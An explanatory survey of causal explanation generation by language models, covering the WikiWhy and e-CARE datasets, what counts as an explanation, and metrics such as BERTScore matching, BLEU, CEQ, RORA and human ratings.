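# How language models are led to explain the steps between a cause and an effect

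## What are the steps between a cause and an effect, and why ask a model for them?

Causal explanation generation is a natural language processing task in which a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) receives a cause and its effect and writes the statements that connect them. If the cause is a country's use of coal power and the effect is lost working days, the model has to state that burning coal pollutes the air and that the pollution makes people ill. Each statement is an intermediate step, and the steps together make up a causal explanation.

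Much of the early work relies on two datasets. *e-CARE* (Du, Ding and colleagues, 2022) contains general principles that explain everyday events, and *WikiWhy* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) contains step-by-step explanations of facts from Wikipedia. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) lists both among its three representative benchmarks for the task.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

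A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, a neural network takes in all the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery* (Allein and Moens, 2026) gives the probability of a token with score l as e^l divided by the sum of the same quantity over the whole vocabulary. The program samples a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end.

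The scores depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training sets. Anyone who wants different output can change the text or the weights.

Prompting changes the text a model starts from, which is called the prompt. In zero-shot prompting, the prompt holds only an instruction, while in few-shot prompting it also holds a handful of exemplars, which are worked examples of what the model should produce. Ho and colleagues gave GPT-3, a large model from OpenAI, an exemplar whose cause is the size and reddish tint of red maple buds, whose effect is that people can often see the buds from a distance, and whose explanation is that red stands out from far away. After a few such exemplars, the prompt gives a new cause and effect and leaves the explanation blank. The model then writes an explanation in the same manner, because that is now a likely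 continuation. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the exemplars have no influence on a later prompt that omits them.

Exemplars can also teach a model things that nobody intended. Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, left them out for this reason. They wanted to see how many explanations a model offers by itself and how long and detailed these are, and a worked example would have suggested a number, length and level of detail.

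Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on examples of the desired output. Here the examples are pairs of cause and effect, each with a reference explanation that people wrote or approved. Training gradually adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens of the reference explanation become more probable after the pair. Afterwards the model needs no exemplars in its prompt, because it has already learned from the examples during training.

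Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. Prompting is the usual way to do this, since a prompt cannot change the model's weights. Training can give a model a new ability, but it can also merely elicit an existing one. Training on a few thousand explanations may teach a model how causes work, or only that the user wants an explanation at this point, and the output looks the same either way.

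Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before it gives an answer. *CausalFlip* (2026) represents the output as one sequence z = [s; y], where s is the reasoning and y is the final answer, which the model generates conditioned on s. In causal explanation generation, the steps between cause and effect are the final answer rather than support for one, so a reader can judge the quality of the explanation directly.

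### What counts as an explanation

Ho and colleagues define the task formally. Let C be the cause and E the effect. An explanation X is a series of sentences S₁, S₂, …, Sₖ such that

C ∧ S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ … ∧ Sₖ ⊢ E

The sign ∧ means "and", and ⊢ means "entails", meaning that if everything on the left is true, the right-hand side must be true too. In the simplest version of the task, the model receives both C and E and writes X. In a harder version, it receives only the question "Why is it the case that E?" and must find the cause before it can explain it.

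The example of coal in Turkey comes from their dataset. In full it runs:

- C: The use of coal power in Turkey
- S₁: Burning coal leads to air pollution
- S₂: Air pollution causes sickness and early death
- S₃: Sick and dead people cannot work
- E: 1.4 million working days were lost across the population of Turkey in 2019

C alone implies nothing about anybody's job. S₁ links the power station to the air, S₂ links the air to people's bodies, and S₃ links their bodies to their work. Each sentence reuses a term that the previous one introduced, so a reader who knows nothing about coal can follow every step.

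However, the explanation does not prove its conclusion. It omits the premises that people in Turkey breathe the air around the power stations and that those who fell ill had jobs to miss. "Air pollution causes sickness" is true of populations but false of many individuals. The figure of 1.4 million, as opposed to 14,000, also can't be derived from these premises and has to come from a count or an estimate. A real entailment would need more premises about exposure, dose, employment and the size of the workforce, and few people would recognise the resulting public-health model as an answer to "why?".

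Human explanations usually leave out steps. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, calls everyday explanations necessarily incomplete, because people do not start from axioms and write down every deductive step. Philosophers once proposed a deductive model of explanation, but Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that most researchers no longer accept it as a theory of how people explain things day to day. People pick one or two causes from many. They can tell a child why a bouncing ball stops without going back to the Big Bang. They also leave out whatever they believe the listener already knows. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) treats unstated common sense and unnamed causes as separate sources of incompleteness.

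So the ⊢ in the definition is best read as a direction. A good explanation brings the reader close enough to E that the rest is obvious. How close that is depends on the reader, whom the definition leaves out. The definition also doesn't specify how detailed the steps should be. Adding fine particles and inflamed lungs between S₁ and S₂ would make the explanation longer, and either arguably better or just more tedious.

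It leaves out a third thing, the contrast implied by a question, which Miller considers central. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened *rather than something else*. In his example, a woman named Elizabeth opens a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was to leave the door shut, but it is useless if the alternative was to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot explains that equally well. WikiWhy's pairs of cause and effect don't state an alternative. The three sentences about coal explain why Turkey lost any working days, but not why it lost 1.4 million rather than half a million. Both a person writing a reference explanation and a model have to guess which contrast matters.

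### Chains, supporting facts and principles

The datasets differ in how the statements connecting C to E relate to one another.

In a chain, each step leads to the next. Ho and colleagues give the example of calcium metal, which reacts exothermically with water and acids. Exothermic reactions release heat, and intense heat damages tissue, so calcium metal is toxic. The order matters because the reaction produces the heat that causes the damage.

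Later work defines the chain more strictly. Allein and colleagues require every step to be an event written as a noun phrase, with at least one event between the given cause and the given effect. For example, climate change leads to excessive rainfall, which leads to flooding. Each link is a small causal claim, so a researcher can split the chain into pairs and check them one by one. This is an advantage over free sentences, but sound links do not guarantee a sound chain. The same researchers give the example of cold leading to narrowed blood vessels, then raised blood pressure, a stroke and death. Every link can hold, yet cold weather does not usually kill people this way, because blood pressure has to rise past a threshold before it leads to a stroke.

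A chain also shows only one route from the cause to the effect. People who agree that one event causes another may have different routes in mind. For climate change, for example, one route may go through too much rain and another through too little. Allein and Moens therefore have models build a graph, in which several chains between the same two events share some of their steps.

Supporting facts, unlike the steps in a chain, can come in any order. In another example from Ho and colleagues, the cause is that the USSR traded mostly with its neighbours in the Eastern Bloc, and the effect is that its merchant marine saw little use under Stalin. The explanation consists of three facts: land connects the countries of the Eastern Bloc, a merchant marine trades by sea, and traders prefer more direct routes. None of these facts leads to the next, but together they rule out the alternatives to the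 effect. Ho and colleagues treat such a set as the general case, because any chain becomes a set if you ignore its order.

Du and colleagues look instead for the general principle that lets a cause have its effect. In one of their examples, Tom holds a copper block in his hand and heats it over a fire, and his fingers feel burnt. The explanation is that copper is a good thermal conductor. This is a general fact about copper rather than an event between the heating and the pain, so it also explains why the designers of a computer that sheds heat badly would add copper tubes to it. A chain of steps (the flame heats one end of the block, the heat spreads through the metal, the metal burns the skin) would describe Tom's case in much more detail but wouldn't explain the copper tubes.

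Real explanations mix these forms. The Turkish example is ordered like a chain, but its sentences state general truths, as in e-CARE, rather than describing events in Turkey. "Sick and dead people cannot work" is more an undisputed fact that the explanation needs than a stage in a process.

Some things called explanations do not belong in any of these groups. Tan sorts the human explanations in language datasets into mechanisms, evidence and procedures. Evidence is the passage that supports an answer. A procedure is a rule for reaching the answer, such as looking for the words "and his wife" between two names to find out whether the people are married. Only mechanisms explain how one thing brings about another. A Wikipedia sentence containing the word "because" is good evidence that a causal link exists, but it may not explain how the link works.

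### Explaining a link and judging whether there is one

A model asked to connect "coal power" and "lost working days" can take it as given that the two are connected, and has to explain how. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues distinguish this ability to explain a causal relation from the ability to identify one. Identifying includes tasks such as deciding whether one event in a text caused another, or choosing the more plausible of two causes. Explaining covers the mechanism or process by which a cause leads to its effect.

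A model can be good at explaining causal links and poor at judging whether they exist. Zhao and colleagues report that early tests of OpenAI's GPT models found comparatively strong explanations alongside severe causal hallucination, a tendency to label one event the cause of another whether or not it was. Such a model will produce plausible steps for a false link, which makes the claim look better supported without adding any evidence. Allein and Moens caution that their own graphs represent the reasoning people might go through when they believe a causal claim, and that this reasoning may be incomplete, contested or false.

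People can also confuse an explanation of the world with a model's explanation of itself. The steps between coal and lost working days describe the world, so they can be checked against it. But when someone asks a model why it chose an answer, an honest reply would describe the model's own computation. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) defines that computation as the complete causal story of how the model turns its input into its output, and offers a test for part of it. The test removes one step from a reasoning text, keeps all the others, and lets the model continue from there. If the meaning of the next step changes, that step depended on the removed one; otherwise it did not, even if it reads like a consequence.

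*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) sets a stricter condition for a model that answers a question because of some cue in it and then has to explain why. The explanation has access to the real cause only if swapping the model's internal representation of the cue for that of another cue moves the explanation towards what the model would have written under the other cue. The swap must also move it further than an equal disturbance that carries no information about any cue.

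Faithfulness is the degree to which written steps reflect what determined the model's answer. It is independent of whether the steps are true. A model may write a correct account of how coal affects the lungs and leads to absenteeism, even though it picked "coal" from a list of possible causes because coal came first. Human explanations can be unfaithful too. Tan cites the psychological finding that people's reports of their own mental processes can be highly inaccurate, and notes that admissions decisions based on race can come with legitimate-sounding reasons.

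In the simplest version of WikiWhy, the model is given both a cause and an effect and explains the steps between them. It doesn't choose an answer, so there is little question of whether its explanation reflects how it chose. A correct explanation is evidence of what the model can say about the world, but not of how the model works.

### Why ask for the steps

Ho and colleagues mainly wanted to distinguish models that also represent how A leads to B from those that have only picked up the fact that it does from their training text and can repeat it. They call this the difference between "understanding" and "knowing". The usual questions do not reveal it. For example, a model asked "Why are so many working days lost in Turkey?" can answer "air pollution from coal" from memory, without representing the steps in between.

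Psychology has a similar distinction. Tan borrows an example about cars. Most of us can predict that the engine will start when we turn the ignition switch, but few can explain in any detail why it does. Someone who can explain it can also predict, for example, what will happen if some part of the engine breaks. The difference matters in practice because understanding the mechanism, unlike remembering a single link, also helps with cases that nobody has written down.

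Psychologists distinguish recall, retrieving something from memory, from recognition, finding something familiar when one sees it. A model that picks the right steps out of four options may only have recognised them, or may have picked them for a wrong reason that the choice doesn't reveal. Partly for this reason, Ho and colleagues had models write explanations instead of choosing from a list.

Steps are also likely to be harder to memorise than links, because people seldom write them down. In conversation and in print, people tend to state the cause and the effect and leave the mechanism to be inferred, so it is often missing from the text that models learn from, as Allein and colleagues point out. A model that supplies the mechanism anyway has probably had to construct at least part of it.

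This argument shows only that a model that can explain the steps probably understands them. Textbooks and encyclopedias spell out mechanisms, and each of the three sentences about coal must occur on the web many times, so a model could have memorised them. Nor does a missing explanation show that the model lacks understanding. Ho and colleagues found that GPT-3, asked why A leads to B, sometimes wrote only that B happened because of A. They took this as a possible sign that the model had simply memorised the link. That may be right, but people also write this way, and a model trained on their writing could leave out the steps because its training text often does, even if it could produce them. Tests designed for the purpose are needed to decide between these explanations.

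Besides what they may reveal about models, the steps help people assess causal claims. Allein and Moens are concerned with public argument about the climate, where a causal claim may be mistaken, rest on mere correlation or be intended to mislead. When the steps are written out, readers can find where the claim fails instead of only believing or rejecting it as a whole.

### Building WikiWhy

Ho and colleagues started from the "Good Articles" in a copy of the English Wikipedia dated 23 May 2022, which had been reviewed for accuracy and neutrality. A program picked out passages containing any of seven expressions: "because", "due to", "therefore", "consequently", "resulted in", "resulting in" and "as a result". The researchers left out "since" and "as", which are common and often not causal.

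Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform then did the rest in two stages. In the first, a worker read a passage, wrote down the cause and the effect, and turned them into a question that makes sense by itself. For example, "Why was the river diverted?" was not acceptable, because nobody could answer it without knowing which river. In the second stage, workers explained how the cause leads to the effect, writing one sentence per field. They could see the passage and had a link to the whole article, and they were told not to merely restate that the cause leads to the effect. The researchers checked each worker's first submissions before allowing more, and undergraduate students reviewed by hand the roughly 2,000 entries meant for development and testing.

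The resulting dataset has 9,406 entries on eleven topics and 14,238 steps, an average of 1.51 steps per explanation. Only 36% of the explanations have two or more steps, and the rest are a single sentence rather than a sequence.

The links in this design are real and come from a vetted source, so a model's failed explanation is unlikely to be due to a flawed question. The topics are broad enough that a model needs more than school science. The pairs make sense without their passages, and a model has to explain them using what it learned in training.

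Longer reasoning is hard to test with WikiWhy because so few entries need any, and most entries can't be used to test whether a model puts its steps in the right order. Variety is also hard to test. Allein and colleagues object that WikiWhy has only one explanation for each pair, and that its steps are awkward to compare because they mix full sentences with noun phrases. When they asked nine models for every plausible chain between 276 pairs of events, they got more than 16,000 chains. Many of those will be poor or near-duplicates, but a single reference explanation is still a small sample of what a sensible person might accept, and any score based on similarity to it will be too low for some good answers.

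The reference explanations are also not always facts. In a sample screen from the second stage, the cause is that the film of *The Fault in Our Stars* was too much like director Stephen Chbosky's earlier film *The Perks of Being a Wallflower*, and the effect is that he turned it down. The steps given are that a second such film might have endangered an Academy Award nomination and would have made him look like a one-trick pony. Neither is in the passage. When an effect is someone's decision, the steps are often a guess at motives, and a model that guesses differently may be no further from the truth.

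### Building e-CARE

Du and colleagues worked backwards. They began with the explanations and had people invent events to fit them.

The explanations came from GenericsKB, a large collection of general statements such as "Trees remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere". The researchers kept the statements with the top 1% of quality scores and removed any that were longer than 20 words, named a particular person or thing, or only gave something's category (for example, that a monkey is a mammal). About 19,700 remained. One to three annotators then tried to think of a cause and an effect that each statement would explain. If three annotators in turn could not think of any, the researchers dropped the statement.

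The annotator then turned the pair into a multiple-choice question by writing a false alternative to the cause or to the effect. For Tom and his copper block, the true effect is that his fingers feel burnt and the false one is that the block stays the same. Du and colleagues then used a language model to filter out false options that were too easy to spot and replace them with harder ones. After this filtering, models given the two options but not the event chose correctly 54% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who saw the whole question were right 92% of the time.

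The finished dataset has 21,324 questions and 13,048 distinct explanations. To check the explanations, the researchers drew a sample of 200 and showed each to three volunteers, who on average accepted 89.5% as explaining the event in question. A model that reproduced the reference explanations word for word would therefore score only about 90% with similar raters.

Every question in e-CARE comes with an explanation, so researchers can test judging and explaining on the same material and see whether practice at one improves the other. This is harder with WikiWhy, where all the links are true and a model has no false ones to reject. Because e-CARE's explanations are general, researchers should also be able to test transfer. For example, a model that has learnt about copper from the question about Tom's fingers should do better on the question about the computer. In practice, opportunities for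 this test are limited because only some of the statements went to more than one annotator.

e-CARE cannot easily show whether a model can explain all the steps from cause to effect. "Copper is a good thermal conductor" is true, relevant and short, but a model could produce it because the word "copper" appears next to the word "fire". The sentence also leaves out how the heat reaches the hand. Du and colleagues say their explanations are meant to be plausible, not exhaustive or sufficient by themselves. In the terms of the definition above, C ∧ S₁ is far from enough to reach E, and the reader has to supply the missing steps.

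The events are also invented to illustrate a cause, as when Tom is burned by copper, and real causes are rarely so simple. Zhao and colleagues make a broader criticism along these lines about both datasets and most of their successors. In a hospital or on a building site, the evidence for a cause is scattered across long documents and several causes of different strength act together, which makes explaining them a much bigger task than explaining one clear pair at a time.

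Both datasets have been public for years, so their answers may by now be in the web text that models train on. Ho and colleagues anticipated this and published WikiWhy's questions and explanations in separate files, so that a web crawler would be less likely to collect them together. Anyone could still recombine the files and post the result.

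## How is the quality of an explanation measured?

A causal explanation can be worded correctly in many ways, so a program can't mark it like a multiple-choice answer. Most early automatic measures compare the model's explanation with a reference explanation. Such a measure is useful only if it matches people's judgments of the same explanations, and researchers have to test that separately.

### Matching steps to a reference

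To score explanations on WikiWhy, Ho and colleagues split the model's explanation and the reference into sentences. They then compare each sentence of one with each sentence of the other using BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. A neural network turns every token into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. BERTScore pairs each token with its most similar counterpart in the other sentence and averages the similarities. "Illness" can therefore match "sickness", which a count of shared words would miss. Two sentences count as a match if their BERTScore is above 0.64.

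Precision is the share of the model's sentences that match some reference step. Recall is the share of reference steps that the model's sentences cover. Unnecessary sentences lower precision, and missing steps lower recall. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ho and colleagues count matched sentences and covered steps separately, because one long sentence can cover several steps. They add up the counts over the whole test set before dividing, so long explanations affect the score more than short ones.

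Suppose a model explains the link between coal power in Turkey and lost working days, for which the reference steps are pollution (S₁), sickness and death (S₂) and absence from work (S₃). The model writes three sentences, which get these scores (invented for the example):

| Model's sentence | S₁ | S₂ | S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty air makes people ill and shortens their lives | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
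| Coal-fired power stations pollute the air | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Turkey has large coal reserves | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The first sentence matches S₂, the second matches S₁, and the third matches nothing. Precision and recall are both 2/3, so F1 is 2/3 as well.

This score ignores that the model put illness before pollution, so Ho and colleagues also compute an ordered version. The program replaces each of the model's sentences with the reference step it matches, trying every assignment if there are several. It then finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of steps that occurs in both explanations in the same order, with or without gaps. Here the model's order is S₂, S₁ and the reference order is S₁, S₂, S₃. Their longest common subsequence has one step, so precision, recall and F1 all fall to 1/3.

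Most of WikiWhy's reference explanations have only one step, so a model can't get the order wrong. For these, the ordered version differs from the unordered one only in how it treats repetition. If the model writes two sentences and both match the reference step, unordered precision is 2/2 but ordered precision is 1/2, because the common subsequence can use that step only once.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether similarity to a reference is a useful measure of quality. Three undergraduates read each model explanation alongside its reference and judged, yes or no, whether it was similar to the reference and whether it was a valid or correct explanation of the link. The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. So the explanations that people find similar to the reference are mostly the ones they find correct. The figure may be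 somewhat too high, since the same people answered both questions with the reference in front of them, and reading one good explanation may make people less willing to accept a different one.

The automatic score is a much weaker substitute for these judgments. Ordered F1, computed for single explanations, correlated with human-judged similarity at only 0.35, which means it accounts for about 12% of the variation in the judgments. The other correlations were lower. Even 0.35 is probably optimistic, because the researchers tried several similarity measures, underlying models and thresholds, and used the correlation with human judgments to refine their choice. These results also don't establish that F1 tracks correctness, since correlations of 0.82 and 0.35 are compatible with any correlation between F1 and correctness from about −0.25 to 0.82.

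Matching sentence by sentence tracked human ratings better than applying BERTScore to whole explanations when Ho and colleagues used both to compare GPT-3 with its smaller predecessor, GPT-2. With the same sampling settings, human raters accepted 48% of GPT-3's explanations and 6% of GPT-2's. The whole-text scores were 0.79 and 0.76, while unordered F1, which uses sentence matching, was 0.34 and 0.06. Texts on the same subject tend to get a fairly high BERTScore whatever they assert, and the threshold for matching sentences removes most of this effect.

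### Counting shared words

Older measures count the words an explanation shares with a reference. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is roughly the share of the explanation's words and short phrases that also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, and usually puts more weight on how much of the reference the explanation covers.

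Both measures can badly misjudge explanations. In e-CARE, the reference explanation for the example of Tom and his copper block is "Copper is a good thermal conductor". "Copper is a poor thermal conductor" is false but shares five of its six words with the reference. "The heat from the fire travels quickly through the metal to his hand" explains why Tom's fingers feel burnt, but it shares no words with the reference.

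Gao, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?*, found the same problem across a set of models. They asked OpenAI's models to explain e-CARE's cause-effect pairs without showing them examples, and compared the results with those of models fine-tuned on the dataset. GPT-4 had the lowest BLEU score, 6.5 out of 100, but the best human rating of any model, with 85% of its explanations accepted. A small, older network scored 18.7 on BLEU, though raters rejected every explanation it wrote. Meta's LLaMA 7B, after fine-tuning, scored 40.3, higher than explanations written by people, which scored 35.5.

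The main reason is that the OpenAI models wrote longer explanations. e-CARE's references are single short sentences, and fine-tuning teaches a model to write in the same way. The OpenAI models had seen no references and wrote more fully, so a smaller share of their words could match. Extra length affects ROUGE-L less, but it couldn't distinguish the models either. GPT-4 scored 39.8 and a fine-tuned FLAN-T5, from Google, scored 42.8, while raters preferred GPT-4 by 19 percentage points. Gao and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned models sometimes just repeated the events they were supposed to explain, which does little to reduce the word overlap with the references.

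Scores based on references are a particular problem when researchers compare prompting with fine-tuning, because they favour the model that has trained on references from the same dataset, whether or not its explanations are better.

### Measuring the rise in causal strength

Du and colleagues wanted a score that doesn't compare the explanation with a reference. Their Causal Explanation Quality score (CEQ) relies on causal strength, an estimate from 0 to 1 of how reasonable it is to say that one event causes another. For a true cause-effect pair, the correct value is 1. A program that knows too little will estimate less than that, and a good explanation should supply some of the missing information and so raise the estimate. CEQ is the size of the rise. With C for the cause, E for the effect and X for the explanation:

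CEQ = cs(C, E | X) − cs(C, E)

To find the causal strength with the explanation included, the program joins X to the cause, then to the effect, and keeps the higher result:

cs(C, E | X) = max[cs(C + X, E), cs(C, E + X)]

The strength between two texts comes from the strengths between their words. The program adds up the values for every pair of a word wᵢ from the cause and a word wⱼ from the effect, and divides by the total number of words N in both texts:

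cs(C, E) = Σ cs(wᵢ, wⱼ) / (N_C + N_E)

The strength of a word pair depends on how often the two words occur together in a large body of text, compared with how often each occurs at all:

cs(wᵢ, wⱼ) = Count(wᵢ, wⱼ) / (Count(wᵢ) × Count(wⱼ)^0.66)

The division stops common words from appearing to cause everything. The exponent of 0.66, which Du and colleagues took from earlier work, reduces the penalty on common effect words.

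As an example, let the cause be "heated copper", the effect "burnt fingers" and the explanation "metal conducts heat". The word-pair strengths are invented:

| | burnt | fingers |
|---|---|---|
| heated | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| copper | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| metal | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| conducts | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| heat | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Without the explanation, only the first two rows count. They add up to 1.0, and dividing by four words gives 0.25. If the explanation is added to the cause, all five rows count. They add up to 2.5, and dividing by seven words gives 0.36. Assuming that adding it to the effect instead gives a lower score, CEQ is 0.36 minus 0.25, or about 0.11.

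The same numbers produce some odd results. "Heat conducts metal" has the same CEQ as "metal conducts heat" because it has the same words. If "never" has no association with burns or fingers, "metal never conducts heat" still gets a positive score of 0.06. The single word "heat" gets 0.17, more than the full sentence, because it has a strong association and adds only one word to the divisor.

Du and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.247 for CEQ, 0.032 for BLEU and 0.021 for ROUGE. CEQ did best, but all three correlations are weak. The accompanying p-values imply a sample of about 100 explanations, which gives CEQ's correlation a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.42. The interval for BLEU reaches 0.23, so CEQ's lead over BLEU is uncertain.

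A false explanation can also score well. In one example, a man has an infection with gram-positive bacteria, and a doctor raises his level of lysozyme. The reference explanation is that lysozyme destroys the cell walls of bacteria. GPT-2 wrote that lysozyme is a chemical which the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* produces to kill bacteria. This appears to be wrong, since lysozyme is best known as an enzyme in tears and egg white. Yet it got a CEQ of 0.193, above the average of 0.144 for explanations written by people, apparently just because it repeated the words "lysozyme" and "bacteria".

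Du and colleagues give the same fine-tuned GPT-2 a CEQ of 0.105 in one table and 0.035 in another without explaining the difference, although its BLEU score, ROUGE score and human rating are identical in both. A version of GPT-2 that they trained to judge causes as well as explain them scored 0.042. Depending on which figure is right, the extra training either raised CEQ slightly or more than halved it.

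### Human ratings

Since automatic scores agree so poorly with people, the most informative results in these studies are human ratings. Ho and colleagues gave a panel of three undergraduates a random sample of 50 explanations from each model and setting, with four criteria to mark true or false:

- Correctness: the explanation is complete and satisfying.
- Concision: it says everything it needs to and nothing more.
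- Fluency: the writing has no mechanical mistakes.
- Validity: it makes logical sense and contains nothing untrue, whether or not it explains the link.

For a fifth criterion, preference, the panel compared the explanation with the reference and recorded a win, a tie or a loss.

The name "correctness" is a little misleading, because raters use it to assess completeness and assess truth under "validity". An explanation can easily be valid without being correct. For example, "Turkey burns coal, and sick people stay at home" contains nothing false, but it omits the pollution that connects its two halves. When GPT-3 had to find the cause as well as explain it, the panel found 72% of its explanations valid and only 14% correct. Concision also means little by itself, because a model can be concise by leaving out the explanation.

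Du and colleagues asked their raters a less demanding question, whether the explanation can explain the causal fact. "Copper is a good thermal conductor" passes that test, but a strict rater might not call it complete. Percentages from e-CARE and WikiWhy are therefore not comparable, even if both papers call them human evaluation.

Fifty explanations are also a small sample. If raters accept a share p of n explanations, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. GPT-3's best setting had a human-judged correctness of 66%, which with n = 50 gives a standard error of 6.7 percentage points and an interval from about 53% to 79%. Two settings with acceptance rates near one half need to differ by about 20 points before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Some published shares, such as 0.481 and 0.065, are impossible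 with exactly 50 explanations and three raters, so the sample sizes must have varied slightly.

Gao and colleagues rated 100 explanations from each OpenAI model. That sample size narrows the interval around GPT-4's score of 85% to between 78% and 92%, which is still far too wide to rank GPT-4 above two older models that scored 82% and 83%.

Raters may also disagree with one another, and a simple percentage of agreement hides how much of it is luck. If two raters each accept 90% of explanations at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

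κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raters who agreed on 97% in this case would have a kappa of 0.15/0.18, or 0.83. Du and colleagues report a similar kappa, 0.832, for the volunteers who checked e-CARE's reference explanations. Most of those explanations were good, however, and people may agree less about the borderline ones that models produce.

### Explanations that give away the answer

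Another way to test an explanation is to give it to a second model and see whether it helps. In *Explanations explained*, Zaninello, Dessì and colleagues (2025) had one model explain how two sentences are related, then had a second model work out the relation with the explanation as a hint. On e-CARE, the second model had to say whether one event caused the other. Three models given this task averaged 50% without a hint, 59% with a human explanation, and between 68% and 89% with explanations from other models, depending on which model wrote them.

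The same researchers updated the idea behind CEQ. They took causal strength from a neural network trained on cause-effect pairs, which represents each word with numbers that depend on its context. The strength of a text pair is then Σ aᵢⱼ |cos(cᵢ, eⱼ)|, where cos measures the similarity between a cause token and an effect token, and the weight aᵢⱼ reflects how important that pair is in the network. On e-CARE, this strength correlated with the second model's accuracy at 0.54. That correlation was computed from only eight averages, so it would have to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant. The human explanations had the highest causal strength but helped less than those of any of the three models.

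A hint can also help merely by giving away the answer. Zaninello and colleagues replaced words such as "yes" and "no" with a placeholder to prevent this. But even without those words, an explanation of why one event leads to another still implies that it does.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, tried to correct for such leaks. One of their yes-or-no general-knowledge test questions is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. A proper explanation is that he is a person and people can ride horses. "The answer is True" explains nothing, but it gives the second model the answer, so a measure based on accuracy alone will give it the highest score.

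RORA works in three stages. First, a small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation without seeing the question. Such a simple model can hardly reason, so the words it relies on are probably the ones that leak the answer. Next, another model rewrites those words to fit each possible answer, which produces a "true" version and a "false" version of every explanation and leaves most of the rest alone. Finally, the researchers train an evaluating model on all the versions and penalise it for relying on anything that differs between them. The score is the average of

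log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x)

where x is the question, r the explanation and y the right answer. The second probability comes from a model that sees only the question. If the explanation raises the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.6, it scores log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18.

The correction largely worked. Human explanations scored 0.115 on average, and adding "The answer is True" to them raised this only to 0.119. The bare answer scored 0.038. An older measure, which compares accuracy with and without the explanation, gave the human explanations 0.138 and both of the other texts 0.406. Jiang and colleagues also had people rate explanations that four models had written for 229 questions. RORA's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with these ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV, an earlier measure that also compares probabilities.

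RORA doesn't check facts, as its developers acknowledge, so a false explanation that points to the right answer can score well. It also needs a hidden answer to predict, which the simplest version of WikiWhy doesn't have. The closest thing to a leaked answer in that version is the empty restatement "B because A". Human raters can reject it as incomplete, but it still shares words with a reference explanation.

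### Learning from ratings and checking facts

The Acceptability score is a model's estimate of the probability that a person would accept an explanation. Its developers trained T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion weights, on people's verdicts about machine-written explanations. Given a problem, its answer and a new explanation, the trained model outputs the score. This method needs neither a reference explanation nor a second task.

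*Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (Yang, Glockner and colleagues, 2025) compared this score with human ratings of 1,560 explanations, each rated by three people. The score had a rank correlation of 0.484 with the ratings, compared with 0.387 for the best of three competing measures, all built on newer and more general language models. This suggests that a model trained on the right kind of verdicts can do better than one given long instructions.

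The tasks were to judge whether one text follows from another, whether evidence supports a claim and whether a summary is accurate. None involved explaining how a cause leads to an effect, so anyone using the Acceptability score for that would first need to check it against new ratings. The score was also biased in a way that affects comparisons between training methods. Human raters gave slightly higher marks to most models fine-tuned on a full dataset, but the score was often higher for those fine-tuned on a few examples.

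An explanation that people accept may still be false. To check it, a person or a program can break it into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false separately. For example, "Air pollution causes sickness and early death" contains one claim about sickness and one about early death. The person or program then looks up each claim in a trusted source, and the score is the share of claims that the source supports.

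However, a list of true claims need not explain anything. "Turkey has large coal reserves" would pass the check but would not help explain lost working days. A chain can also be false even when each of its links is true, as in Allein and colleagues' example of cold weather and strokes. Atomic checking therefore tests whether the claims are true, but a separate test of completeness is also needed.

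The opposite mistake is to reject a good explanation because it differs from the only reference answer. *CommonWhy* (2026) reduces this risk by listing each cause as a separate, equally valid answer when an effect has several. Its 15,000 questions concern people, places and things in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each accepted answer sets out the properties and relations that would be enough to produce the effect. A model can still give a good explanation that the dataset doesn't include.

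### Twelve attributes

Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, argue that asking which of two explanations is better reveals too little about why it is better. They collected twelve attributes from earlier research to score separately: faithfulness, hallucination, repetition, informativeness, plausibility, self-consistency, source consistency, grammar, arithmetic accuracy, conciseness, completeness and correctness.

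Several of these criteria match WikiWhy's under other names. WikiWhy's "correctness" is closest to completeness here, and its "validity" covers both correctness and self-consistency. Two papers can therefore report different "correctness" scores for the same explanation without disagreeing about it. Faithfulness, in the new list, means that either the model's computation or the provided evidence supports the explanation. A rater who sees only the text can judge whether the evidence supports it, but not whether the computation does.

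The researchers then looked for the attributes that best predict human preferences. They took 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, and 80 questions from a smaller test set. They trained a program to predict preferences from the attribute scores and used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each attribute contributed to each prediction. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the strongest predictors.

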